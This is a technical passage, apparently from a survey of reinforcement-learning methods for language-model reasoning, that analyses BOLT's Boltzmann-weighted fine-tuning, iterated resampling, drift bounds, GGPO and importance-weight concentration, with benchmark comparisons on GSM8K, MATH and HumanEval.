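If every weight is 1, the fitted policy is the same as the sampler. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested this on the stored completions from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the original 1.7-billion-parameter base model on each batch in order, without using the rewards or removing wrong answers. On average across four benchmarks, its scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's.

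The order of the batches mattered. When the batches were reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as training reached the early batches. Training repeatedly on the last batch alone, which held 0.1% of the run's completions, came within one point of the run's final performance on three benchmarks. A smaller model, with 360 million parameters, needed more data. It was still 5.2 points from the final performance after training on one batch, and 0.9 points from it after training on the last 50.

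The last batch was so valuable because it came from a model that had already improved. Training the base model on its own unweighted completions would not have changed it on average, since it already matched their distribution. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better sampling distribution and comparatively little into learning from it.

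Repeating the original reinforcement-learning updates on the stored data first raised accuracy on MATH-500, then reduced it almost to zero by step 100. These updates subtract the average reward, which gives failures negative weights. Once the new model differs slightly from the one that generated the data, the subtraction pushes the two further apart. Fine-tuning with positive weights avoids this problem because it pulls the model towards a fixed policy.

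### The price of a missing answer

Let S be the set of completions stored for a prompt, and let π*(S) be the total probability that the Boltzmann target gives them. Shu and colleagues show that a policy restricted to S falls short of the best value of the penalised objective by at least

β log(1/π*(S)).

Dymetman's identity again gives the shortfall of a policy Q as β × KL(Q ‖ π*). For a completion in S, the target probability is π*(S) times its probability within S. If Q uses only completions in S, the divergence therefore splits into two parts:

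KL(Q ‖ π*) = KL(Q ‖ π* restricted to S) + log(1/π*(S)).

The best Q copies the target's proportions within S and makes the first part zero. The second part doesn't depend on Q.

In the example, 100 completions have about a 37% chance of including no correct answer. If none is correct, the stored completions account for at most 10% of the target's probability, so the loss is at least 0.147 × log 10, or about 0.34. The best possible value of the objective is also about 0.34, and the untrained model's value is 0.01. Training without a correct answer therefore loses the entire gain it could have made on this prompt.

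Extra epochs and a better optimiser can only bring the model closer to the best Q, which still has this loss. A lower β increases the loss because the target then gives more probability to the missing answers. In the example, the loss is 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A higher β reduces the loss only because the target gives those answers less probability. Removing the loss requires new completions, either from the same reference policy or, as in BOLT's later rounds, from the improved model.

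The restriction to S is artificial for a neural network, which gives some probability to completions it has never seen. There are so many ways to write a correct solution that even a good stored set would hold only a tiny part of the target. The formula is more informative when we treat all correct completions as one outcome and all failures as another, as the example does. Even then, it describes what a prompt's own stored completions can teach and doesn't limit the final pass rate, because the network may learn a method from other prompts that also solves this one. For example, Sheng and colleagues' model improved on test problems after training on a single batch of 4,096 completions to other problems.

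### A stable normaliser on a set of failures

If all 100 completions in the example fail, exp(r/β) is 1 for each of them, so BOLT's estimate of Z is exactly 1, while the true value is 9.9. A developer who checked only the estimate's stability would miss this error, because the estimate has no spread and another all-fail set would give the same value.

When every sample for a prompt is wrong, each failure gets a weight of 1 when it should get about 0.1. Training on this prompt teaches the model to reproduce its own wrong answers, and an exact fit would lower the pass rate from 1% to zero. Such a set would contribute nothing to GRPO's reward-based update or to ReFit, but BOLT gives it the same total weight as a set that contains correct answers.

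Shu and colleagues point out that an error in Z changes all of a prompt's weights by the same factor, so it preserves the ratio between the weights of hits and failures. This helps only if the set contains a hit. They recommend checking each prompt's hit rate before training. To divide a sampling budget, they first give every prompt enough completions to make a hit likely, then distribute the rest to reduce the error in Z. With a 0/1 reward, the second step favours prompts of medium difficulty, much as VIP does, but hard prompts still get the minimum from the first step.

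### Few hits carry most of the information

Data that contains a hit can still be unreliable, because a few heavily weighted completions can dominate the result. The effective sample size, N/C₂, measures this effect. Here N is the number of samples and C₂ is the average of the squared weight w² under the reference policy. If all weights are 1, C₂ is 1 and every sample counts in full.

For a 0/1 reward, let s be the target pass rate. Correct completions have a total probability of p under the reference and s under the target, so each has a weight of s/p. Failures have a weight of (1 − s)/(1 − p). Averaging the squares gives

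C₂ = s²/p + (1 − s)²/(1 − p).

The second term is never negative. If the target pass rate is at least 1 − η, then

C₂ ≥ (1 − η)²/p.

In the example, C₂ is about 0.81/0.01, or 81, so 1,000 samples count as about 12. This is close to the number of hits, ten on average, because the hits carry 90% of the weight. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of solutions that use a particular method, the standard error of the weighted average could be as high as 0.28. The same bound gives 0.03 for 1,000 equally weighted samples.

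This cost grows in proportion to 1/p, as the wait for a first hit does. At p = 0.001 and the same target, 1,000 samples count as only 1.2. A lower target pass rate helps: a target of 0.5 at p = 0.01 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 completions to about 40. (A low effective sample size can also be a sign of stale data, when the sampler has fallen behind the policy in training.)

A small set of 100 completions has about a 37% chance of containing exactly one hit, and BOLT would then fit a policy that gives that completion a probability of 0.9. Training would reinforce the completion just as strongly if it reached the answer by luck or if the verifier accepted it by mistake.

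### Capping the weights

Capping the largest weights reduces this variance but changes the policy that training fits. For a cap of c, Shu and colleagues derive the capping method that loses the least value. It multiplies all the weights by a common factor, then lowers any above c to c, with the factor chosen so that the average weight remains 1. The table shows the results for the example, with the loss measured against the original target.

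| Cap | Pass rate of the fitted policy | Effective size of 1,000 samples | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 12 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 215 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 550 | 0.26 |

A cap of 10 makes the data more than 40 times as efficient but removes most of the intended improvement. With a 0/1 reward, a cap has the same effect on a prompt as a higher β. For instance, the cap of 50 gives the same policy as a β of about 0.22.

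A cap mainly affects hard prompts. The weight of a hit is s/p, which can't exceed 1/p, so a cap of 50 has no effect on prompts with a pass rate above 0.02. A developer who adds a cap to stabilise training may therefore weaken the signal on the prompts where correct answers are rare.

Estimating Z from a small set has a similar effect to an explicit cap. The estimated weights average 1 over a prompt's N completions, so none can exceed N. With eight completions, a hit gets a weight of at most 8, although the correct weight in the example is 90. Over many prompts with p = 0.01, about 92% of the sets would contain no hit, so hits would receive only about 8% of the total weight instead of 90%.

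*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) supports training on old completions after entirely removing the weights that correct for the difference between the sampler and the learner. It argues that these weights can let a few completions dominate an update. Removing them avoids extreme weights, but also loses the correction that would keep the original target.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

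Shu and colleagues compared BOLT with four other methods on Qwen3-8B, using grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added parameters. On GSM8K, they drew eight completions per prompt. On MATH, they trained on 12,000 prompts and limited completions to 2,048 tokens.

SFT and VAR both trained on worked solutions, but VAR weighted them by exponentiated scores from a reward model. GRPO generated new completions throughout training, while ReFit and BOLT used a fixed set of completions from the reference policy.

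| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K hours | MATH accuracy | MATH hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 87.72% | – | 55.80% | – |
| SFT | 88.40% | 2.85 | 57.26% | 5.93 |
| VAR | 88.64% | 6.46 | 60.17% | 12.82 |
| ReFit | 89.23% | 6.96 | 58.36% | 14.31 |
| GRPO | 90.01% | 45.35 | 61.37% | 55.68 |
| BOLT | 90.67% | 6.79 | 61.96% | 13.79 |

BOLT slightly outperformed GRPO and took 85% less time on GSM8K and 75% less on MATH. It also reduced peak memory by 31% and 18%, respectively. Shu and colleagues describe the time saved as optimisation time because BOLT generates and scores its completions beforehand, so the time savings don't measure how much total computation it saves.

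Each result comes from a single run, and the differences in accuracy between BOLT and GRPO are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so BOLT's lead of 0.66 points is about nine questions. Results on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, suggest how much runs can vary. BOLT's best score on GSM8K was 54.44% and GRPO's was 53.17%, but a separate BOLT run on a single GPU peaked at 52.92%.

In the comparison with ReFit, both methods used completions from the same source. BOLT scored 1.44 points higher on GSM8K and 3.60 points higher on MATH, which Shu and colleagues attribute to its better-matched target. But BOLT also gives hard prompts more influence than ReFit does, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of this from the effect of the exponential weights. Either effect could explain the larger gain on MATH, where the model fails more often.

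Training longer on the fixed set eventually reduced accuracy in some runs. The main BOLT run on Qwen3-0.6B peaked after 5,000 steps and fell to 51.78% by step 9,000, while GRPO was still improving slowly. On a 9-billion-parameter model, BOLT reached 95.12% after 16,000 steps and fell back to the untrained model's 92% by step 24,000. These declines look more like overfitting to the stored completions than the effect of missing correct answers, which would explain a plateau.

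Fine-tuning on the model's own completions may also protect its other abilities. After training on GSM8K, accuracy on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 0.25 points with BOLT and 2.05 points with SFT. These results also come from single runs.

Shu and colleagues didn't record how many prompts had no correct answer in their stored sets, the effective sample size or the error in Z. The untrained model already solved about 88% of GSM8K's test questions and 56% of MATH's, so correct answers were probably common in the stored sets. The experiments therefore support one-shot training where the reference policy often succeeds, but they barely test it on prompts with pass rates near 1%.

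## Resampling from the improved model, round by round

In one-shot training, the base model generates every completion, so later completions are no more likely to be correct than earlier ones. Once training has raised the pass rate, even slightly, sampling the next batch from the improved model should yield more correct answers. Shu and colleagues use this in an iterated version of BOLT. After each round of weighted fine-tuning, the trained model becomes the reference policy and samples the completions for the next round.

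### The exact path

Suppose every round reaches its Boltzmann target exactly. The first round turns the base policy π₀ into a policy π₁ proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). The second round does the same to π₁:

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ × exp(2r/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each round's normaliser Z scales all completions to a prompt by the same factor, so it drops out. After K rounds, the policy is

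π_K(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(K × r(x, y)/β).

This is also the Boltzmann target of a single round at temperature β/K. With a 0/1 reward, the pass rate p_K after K rounds satisfies

p_K/(1 − p_K) = e^(K/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀),

so each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). With graded rewards, if every correct completion scores at least γ more than every incorrect one, the odds grow by a factor of at least e^(γ/β) per round. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the same path for a different training loss. The path therefore depends on the target of each round and not on the loss that fits it.

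Because the odds grow by a constant factor each round, the number of rounds needed depends only weakly on how rare the correct answer was at the start. Reaching a pass rate of one half takes β × ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) rounds. At β = 1, that is about 7 rounds from a pass rate of one in a thousand and 14 from one in a million. With a fixed sampler, the average number of samples needed to get a first correct answer grows a thousandfold between these two cases.

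A single completion from the exact policy after K rounds earns, on average, at most β × ln(N)/K less reward than Best-of-N from the base model. This follows because the policy maximises expected reward minus β/K times its divergence from the base model, and the divergence of Best-of-N from the base model is at most ln N. The ln N limit holds because choosing the best of N completions makes no completion more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. At β = 1, single-answer accuracy after 50 exact rounds is therefore at most 0.1 below that of Best-of-100. Zhang and Zhang's version of this guarantee holds even if some prompts have a pass rate of zero, because Best-of-N fails on those prompts too.

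All of this requires the reference policy to move along with the sampler. If the base model remained the reference, every round would have the same target and the odds would grow by e^(1/β) only once. (In an experiment by Zhang and Zhang, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 33% with a fixed reference and 47% with periodic resets.)

### Mirror descent and the search for rare events

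The exact update is a case of policy mirror descent. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the straight-line distance between parameters, while mirror descent uses a divergence suited to the problem. When that is the KL divergence from the current policy, the best step multiplies each completion's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. This can quickly increase a tiny probability, but a completion with zero probability stays at zero.

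Shu and colleagues also compare the path with the cross-entropy method, a technique for simulating rare events such as network overload. The method draws samples, keeps those that come closest to the event, refits the sampling distribution to them and repeats until the event is common. Both methods shift a sampler step by step towards high scores.

The cross-entropy method, however, normally relies on a graded score. If an overload means a load above 100 and the best early samples reach 60, the next sampler can concentrate around 60 and may produce a 70. A 0/1 verifier gives every failed completion the same reward, so when all completions fail, the rewards don't show which came closest to a solution. The two methods also have different aims. RLVR trains the shifted sampler for use as the final model, whereas rare-event estimation uses it to estimate a probability under the original distribution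 and therefore reweights its samples to correct for the shift.

### Refreshed and one-shot sampling with the same budget

Shu and colleagues compare drawing N completions from the latest model in each of K rounds with drawing all K × N completions from the base model. They prove that, with exact updates, early rounds don't waste samples: for a prompt whose base pass rate p₀ is above 0 and below 1, sampling in rounds is at least as likely to produce a correct completion. With two or more rounds, it is strictly more likely.

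The proof compares the chances of missing every time. Let p_k be the pass rate after k updates. The first round misses with probability (1 − p₀)^N, the second with probability (1 − p₁)^N, and so on, so all K rounds miss with probability

(1 − p₀)^N × (1 − p₁)^N × … × (1 − p_(K−1))^N.

Every exact update raises the odds, so each of these pass rates is at least p₀ and each factor is at most (1 − p₀)^N. The product is therefore at most (1 − p₀)^(KN), the chance that K × N completions from the base model all miss. From the second round onwards the pass rate is strictly above p₀, so the product is strictly smaller than this bound.

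Multiplying the factors is valid because exact updates don't depend on which samples the model draws, so the pass rate in round three can be calculated before round one begins. But in real training, each new model depends on the previous batch.

By the same argument, refreshing the sampler can reduce the number of completions needed. To keep the probability of finding no correct completion below δ, a fixed sampler with pass rate p₀ needs about ln(1/δ)/p₀ completions. With refreshed sampling, ln(1/δ) divided by the average pass rate of the successive samplers is enough.

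### Five rounds from a pass rate of 0.001

In one example, a prompt starts at p₀ = 0.001 and gets 100 completions in each of five rounds. With a temperature of β = 1, each exact update multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

| Round | Pass rate of the sampler | Average hits in 100 completions | Chance of a hit in this round | Chance of a hit so far | Same number of draws from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
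| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.27 | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.73 | 52% | 67% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 86% | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.052 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 99.98% | 39% |

Refreshed sampling finds at least one hit with probability 0.9998, compared with 0.39 for 500 completions from the base model. The base model would need about 8,400 completions to reach 0.9998. Refreshed sampling also produces about eight hits on average, compared with 0.5 from the base model's 500 completions. Most of the eight come in the last round, after which the fifth update raises the pass rate to 0.13.

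These figures depend mostly on the assumption that updates are exact. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 completions is correct, but the exact update raises the pass rate by a factor of 2.7 even then. An algorithm trained on only those failures would have no correct completion to reinforce.

The assumption looks even stranger with smaller rounds. If the model could update exactly after every completion, a hit would be 99% likely within ten draws, compared with about 4,600 for the base model. The theorem doesn't account for what an update requires or where its information comes from. A real sampler diverges from this ideal one, and on a prompt learned in isolation it has to find its first hit at close to the base model's pass rate.

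Once correct answers appear, several gentle rounds have an advantage over one sharp round. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same final target as one round at β = 0.2. In the single sharp round, a correct answer has a weight of about 129, and 500 completions have an effective sample size of 29, meaning they carry as much information as 29 equally weighted ones. In the gentle rounds, no weight exceeds 2.72, and every 100 completions have an effective sample size of at least 89. Shu and colleagues therefore treat the temperature of a round as controlling stability and the number of rounds as controlling how far the policy moves. But the effective sample size measures only how evenly the weights are spread, so it is close to 100 in the first round even though that batch most likely contains no correct answer.

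### A pass rate of zero

With p₀ = 0, the odds start at zero, and multiplying them by e leaves them at zero. All five pass rates are therefore 0, and neither the refreshed samplers nor the base model has any chance of a hit. More rounds, larger batches or a lower temperature don't change this.

In theory, 28 exact rounds at β = 1 would raise the pass rate from p₀ = 10⁻¹² to above one half. But with 100 completions per round, the first 20 rounds would have less than a 3% chance of producing any correct completion, so real training would have nothing to learn from.

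The formula also leaves out what a model learns from other prompts, which may raise or lower its pass rate on this one.

### Iterated BOLT compared with one-shot BOLT

Shu and colleagues compared the two versions of BOLT on three Qwen models. They trained with eight completions per prompt on GSM8K's word problems and 16 per prompt on a collection of programming tasks. They tested coding on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The table gives results for each method's best checkpoint.

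| Test and model | Untrained | One-shot BOLT | Iterated BOLT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29% | 54.44% | 55.46% | 1.02 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.72% | 90.67% | 91.69% | 1.02 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03% | 95.12% | 96.39% | 1.27 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39% | 92.39% | 94.13% | 1.74 |

Iterated BOLT was ahead in all four comparisons. The differences are small, at 13 to 17 questions on GSM8K and about three problems on HumanEval, and each result comes from a single run. Taking the best checkpoint also favours whichever method fluctuates more.

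The learning curves suggest that iterated BOLT gained its advantage on Qwen3-0.6B after step 5,000, when one-shot BOLT peaked and the two methods were nearly level. Iterated BOLT kept improving until step 8,000, then declined to 54.24% by step 10,000. On the 9-billion-parameter model, both methods peaked on GSM8K at step 16,000. By step 24,000, iterated BOLT had lost about half of its gain and one-shot BOLT had lost all of it.

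This pattern fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Iterated BOLT drew new completions in later rounds, so it trained on more data than one-shot BOLT. Fresh data can delay overfitting even when it comes from the unchanged base model. A fair test would give one-shot BOLT the same total number of completions, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the budgets.

They cite rising hit rates from round to round as the sign that resampling from the improved model is working, but their logs contain no coverage counts for individual prompts.

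### Counting the problems solved in each round

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, report the missing kind of count for a different type of model. Their 105-million-parameter model starts from random noise, refines a numerical representation of the whole answer over a fixed number of steps, and then converts the result into tokens, instead of writing one token after another.

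After an initial stage of reinforcement learning, the model was trained in rounds. In each round, the current model answered each of 50,000 problems several times, a program kept the correct answers, and the model learned from them by ordinary fine-tuning. Like STaR, this method trains the model to reproduce only the sampler's correct completions. If the model did this exactly, its pass rate would rise to 1 on every problem it had any chance of solving, so the number of solved problems should never fall.

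It rose on Knights-and-Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, and fell on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The counts below show how many problems the model solved at least once at the start of each round, before it learned from the new answers. Accuracy is measured on separate test problems after the round, using the 64-step generation procedure.

| Task | Round | How the model drew its answers | Problems solved at least once, of 50,000 | Accuracy after the round |
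|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1 | Plain sampling | 35,100 | 45.8% |
| Countdown | 2 | Plain sampling | 31,200 | 46.0% |
| Countdown | 3 | Plain sampling | 31,200 | 45.5% |
| Countdown | 4 | Plain sampling | 31,300 | 45.5% |
| Countdown | 3, after the same round 2 | Guided sampling | 37,200 | 50.0% |
| Countdown | 4 | Guided sampling | 37,800 | 51.4% |
| Knights-and-Knaves | 1 | Plain sampling | 41,100 | 82.1% |
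| Knights-and-Knaves | 5 | Plain sampling | 48,800 | 99.1% |

Before these rounds, accuracy was 50.5% on Countdown and 79.8% on Knights-and-Knaves. Training the model on its own correct answers for one round lowered its Countdown accuracy by almost five points, and it solved 3,900 fewer problems at the start of the next round. Two more plain rounds changed almost nothing.

In a control experiment, Han and colleagues gave the model a correct solution to every Countdown problem, and accuracy fell further, to 40.8%, so unsolved problems don't explain the loss. The fine-tuning itself seems to have undone part of the earlier reinforcement learning. When they started from the model before reinforcement learning, plain rounds raised accuracy from 42.8% to 46.4%. Plain rounds thus ended near 46% whether the model started above or below that accuracy.

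The result also depends on how the model generates its answers. Han and colleagues introduced the rounds mainly to improve a faster 16-step generation procedure. With that procedure, the same plain rounds raised Countdown accuracy from 24.3% to 41.1%.

Guided sampling reversed the decline. It uses a critic, a second network that predicts from an unfinished answer whether the finished answer will be correct. The critic selects the most promising of four unfinished answers and adjusts it towards a higher predicted score at every step. This extra search inflates the guided counts relative to the plain ones. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because the test used the same procedure for both. Guided rounds ended about six points higher in accuracy, and the plain rounds in the table rule out the number of rounds as the cause of that difference.

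The rise on Knights-and-Knaves also calls for some caution. Each round after the first used a new pool of puzzles, so the counts don't follow the same problems over time. The first pool came from the model's training puzzles, which should have been easier, if anything, so the change of pool probably doesn't explain the rise. But Han and colleagues had stopped the model's supervised training early, and four more passes through the data would have raised its accuracy to 99.7% without any reinforcement learning. The rounds finished teaching the model a task it was already well on the way to learning, and they worked equally well when they started from the model that had not had reinforcement learning.

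Countdown used the same 50,000 problems in every round and often allows many solutions, while Knights-and-Knaves used new puzzles each round, each with a single solution. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. They do show that refreshed sampling can reduce the number of problems a model solves, which cannot happen with exact updates.

### What successive batches are worth

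Sheng and colleagues measured the value of early and late batches more directly in replay experiments, which trained a base model on the stored completions of an earlier training run. An exact unweighted fit to a batch reproduces the sampler that produced it, so replaying the batches in order should keep the new model one step behind the original run, and replaying them in reverse should lead it back to the base model. Shuffling the batches mixed completions from early and late samplers. On all four benchmarks, the model trained in shuffled order ended closer to the original run than the one trained in reverse, but further away than the one trained in the original order.

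Knights-and-Knaves is the clearest case because the sampler changed so much. Over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from solving 2.1% of puzzles on a single attempt to solving 69.7%. Fine-tuning the base model on only the last batch, which had 16 answers to each of 256 puzzles, brought it within one percentage point of the final model, averaged over pass@1 to pass@32.

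Replaying one late batch isn't always enough to match the original run. On a maze task, the original run ended with a pass rate of 25.2%. Replaying only its last batch reached 15.7%, and replaying its last ten reached 24.7%. Both replays used the same number of updates, so the extra batches helped by adding variety.

On mathematics, the model needed only a small part of the last batch for most of its improvement. Sheng and colleagues trained the base model on random subsets of that batch's 4,096 completions. Training on only 16 completions recovered about three quarters of the full batch's gain on MATH-500, leaving accuracy 3.3 points lower than with the full batch. Matching the full batch took about 2,000 completions. The model can hardly learn much new mathematics from 16 solutions, so a large part of the gain probably came from a change in how it answers, such as its format or how thoroughly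 it works through each step. A late batch can produce that part of the gain without containing solutions that were rare under the base model.

The replays also begin after the original run has done the search for correct answers, so they don't show how much smaller the early batches could have been or how many prompts the base model would never have answered correctly.

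## When the real sampler drifts from the ideal one

The five-round example assumed that every update reached its Boltzmann target exactly. A real network only approximates the target, and the error carries over to the next round because the updated network draws the next batch. Drift is the distance between the actual sampler and the ideal one at the same round.

### A bound that subtracts drift

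Shu and colleagues measure drift as the total variation distance between the real and ideal samplers. This is half the sum, over all completions, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two samplers assign to each completion. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of completions. The correct completions are one such set, so if the ideal sampler has pass rate p_k after k updates and the drift is η_k, the real sampler's pass rate is at least p_k − η_k.

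With N completions per round, the chance that a round misses is then at most e^(−N(p_k − η_k)). Multiplying over K rounds gives

chance of at least one hit ≥ 1 − exp(−N × sum of (p_k − η_k) over the K rounds),

where negative differences count as zero. Each round contributes its ideal pass rate minus its drift, and a round whose drift exceeds its ideal pass rate contributes nothing. The drift limits must hold whatever the earlier batches contained, because each real model depends on those batches.

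The KL divergence between the ideal and actual samplers also limits drift, because η is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. When correct answers are rare, the divergence must be very small for this bound to be useful. In the third round of the example, the ideal pass rate is 0.0073, so the bound guarantees a contribution from that round only if the divergence over a whole completion is below 2 × 0.0073², or about 0.0001. For a completion of 1,000 tokens, that is about 10⁻⁷ per token. Zhang and Zhang measured a divergence of about 10⁻³ per token between sampler and learner during ordinary training.

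The test is demanding because total variation counts every change in the model's output. A model that reworded all its solutions could have a drift near 1 and an unchanged pass rate. Small drift is enough for refreshed sampling to work, but it isn't necessary. The hit rate in each round is a more direct measure of whether the sampling is working.

### How errors arise and accumulate

In a method like BOLT, the real sampler can drift from the ideal one for several reasons. A small batch may contain no correct completion, or one that gets far too much weight. A noisy estimate of the normaliser Z gives some prompts too much influence on the shared network and others too little. The optimiser may stop before it has fitted the batch. The network may also be unable to represent the target.

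Applying Pinsker's inequality requires the divergence from the ideal sampler, which can't be computed without following the exact path. Shu and colleagues apply it instead to the error of a single round, measured between the trained model and an exact update of the actual previous model. The two quantities are equal after the first update, but in later rounds the divergence from the ideal sampler also includes the effects of earlier errors. Suppose the first update in the example has no effect and every later one is exact. Each later round then has zero error, but the drift grows from 0.0017 in round 2 to 0.032 in round 5 because the sampler stays one round behind the ideal one, whose pass rate nearly triples each round.

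Another of their bounds lets the errors of single rounds add up without compounding. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampler's average reward over K rounds falls short of any comparison policy's reward by at most

β × D/K + 1/(8β) + β × ε.

Here D is the comparison policy's divergence from the base model. The average fitting error ε measures how much further training leaves each model from the comparison policy than an exact update would. More rounds shrink only the first term. At β = 1, the second term alone allows a shortfall of 0.125.

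### Refreshing does not bring the first hit closer

If a prompt has a 0/1 reward and the model learns nothing relevant from other prompts, GRPO's advantages are all zero until a group contains a correct completion, so failures on this prompt don't change the model. The KL penalty has no effect either while the model still equals its reference. Every completion up to and including the first correct one therefore comes from a policy with the original pass rate p₀, however often training refreshes the sampler.

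With p₀ = 0.001, the chance of a first hit within 500 draws is 0.39, the same as for the base model. Refreshing the sampler helps only after the first hit. If that hit came in the first round and every update after it were exact, the other four rounds would produce about eight more hits on average, compared with 0.4 from the base model.

An exact update preserves the proportions among correct completions and among incorrect ones, so the distance between the unchanged model and the ideal sampler is exactly p_k − p₀. Subtracting this drift from p_k leaves p₀ in every round, so the drift bound is 1 − e^(−0.5), which is also 0.39.

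Training on the failures can be worse than skipping them. If BOLT fitted an all-fail set perfectly, the pass rate would be zero from then on, so only the first 100 draws could produce a correct answer. A real network's pass rate would fall less sharply.

| Learner | Pass rate in rounds 1 to 5, before any hit | Chance of a hit in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every update exactly | 0.001, 0.0027, 0.0073, 0.020, 0.052 | 99.98% |
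| Loses the first update, then makes exact ones | 0.001, 0.001, 0.0027, 0.0073, 0.020 | 96% |
| Skips all-fail groups | 0.001 in every round | 39% |
| Fits an all-fail set perfectly | 0.001, then 0 | 9.5% |

The first two learners raise the pass rate before seeing a correct answer. On an isolated prompt, no algorithm can get the information needed for such an update from its own samples.

### Exact updates at ordinary temperatures

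The example used β = 1 to make the growth gradual. Zhang and Zhang trained with β = 0.01. At that value, one exact update would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^100, or about 3 × 10^43.

Training reset the reference about 50 times in 8,000 updates. A Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters ended with an average accuracy of 46.6% on 1,506 test problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model had solved 62.7% of the same problems at least once in 32 attempts, and exact updates on those problems would have raised single-answer accuracy to at least that level. Training used other problems, so the comparison is loose, but accuracy after real training was clearly far below the level predicted for exact updates.

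At β = 0.01, the formula for the ideal path is therefore little use for predicting how many rounds a run needs. Progress depends on how far the optimiser can move the network with the completions it has. The bound on average reward doesn't help either, because its 1/(8β) term is 12.5 and the shortfall can't exceed 1.

### GGPO and the best-of-k guarantee

Zhang and Zhang's method, Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO), tests whether the learner has reached the Boltzmann target. It computes an adjusted reward for each completion,

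R = r − β × log(π/π_ref),

where π and π_ref are the completion's probabilities under the learner and the reference. At the target, log(π/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, so R equals β log Z for every completion to the prompt. Unequal adjusted rewards within a group show that the learner isn't there yet, whichever model generated the completions. For a group of completions, the GGPO loss is

β × log(average of exp(R/β)) − average of R.

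It is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal and positive otherwise. The sampler's probabilities don't appear in it.

When β is small, GGPO's total push towards the correct answers in a group is proportional to the number of incorrect ones. In a group of eight, the push is seven times as strong with one correct answer as with seven. GRPO's total push is strongest when half the group is correct. GGPO therefore favours rare correct answers, but it discards groups whose rewards are all the same, so it also can't learn from a prompt until a group includes a correct answer.

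The comparison with best-of-k sampling holds for exact rounds. In October 2026, Zhang and Zhang proved a version for imperfect rounds, in which a single answer from the trained policy can, under strict conditions, succeed almost as often as best-of-k sampling from the starting policy.

The guaranteed reward falls short of best-of-k by a chosen error plus a fitting term. More rounds and more data reduce the chosen error. The fitting term covers whatever the network can't represent or the optimiser fails to fit, and it grows as the square of the number of rounds, T.

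The square comes from a lemma in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026). Let Δ be how far a round falls short of the best value of its penalised objective. The lemma sums √Δ over all rounds and squares the result, so T equal errors give T²Δ. If the number of rounds doubles, Δ must therefore fall to a quarter of its size to keep the total the same.

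The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary training. The theorem requires β to be at least 2H + 1, where H is the maximum number of tokens, so the experiments' limit of 2,048 tokens would require a β of at least 4,097. Coming within 0.1 of best-of-8 would take about 25,000 rounds. The theorem also assumes that every round uses new prompts and that training keeps uniform groups, which GGPO discards in practice.

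The experiments nevertheless reached similar performance. In one run, the model trained with GGPO had a single-answer accuracy of 46.6%, between the base model's best-of-4 (38.6%) and best-of-8 (47.4%). Two other methods also fell in this range. GRPO reached 42.6%, and AGRO, an earlier method that minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards, reached 45.1%.

### Why importance weights concentrate

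To save time, many systems also let the sampler lag behind the learner, generating completions while the learner trains. This can make a run up to three times as fast, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

An older sampler finds slightly fewer correct answers. *DORA* (2026) reports a pass rate of 58.9% for fresh completions and 55.6% for completions one version old. This 3.3-point gap overstates the effect of the sampler's age, because long completions are more likely to finish after an update and tend to belong to harder problems. The model improved by 0.113 percentage points per step, so a lag of three steps should lower the pass rate by at most 0.34 points.

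Drift poses a greater risk to the update. The standard correction multiplies each completion's contribution by its probability under the learner divided by its probability under the sampler. This importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 5%. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, is then about 78% for completions of 100 tokens, 8% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 2,000 tokens. At the longer lengths, a few completions that happen to have large weights determine almost the whole update.

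Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on samples up to ten updates old, capping each completion's weight at 8. The effective sample size shrank first, then the divergence between sampler and learner jumped, and then accuracy collapsed. Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its value with fresh samples, and subtracts a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update. On a task with tool use, the method matched the best accuracy of training on fresh samples in 42 hours instead of 105. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) softens the weights to reach a chosen effective sample size.

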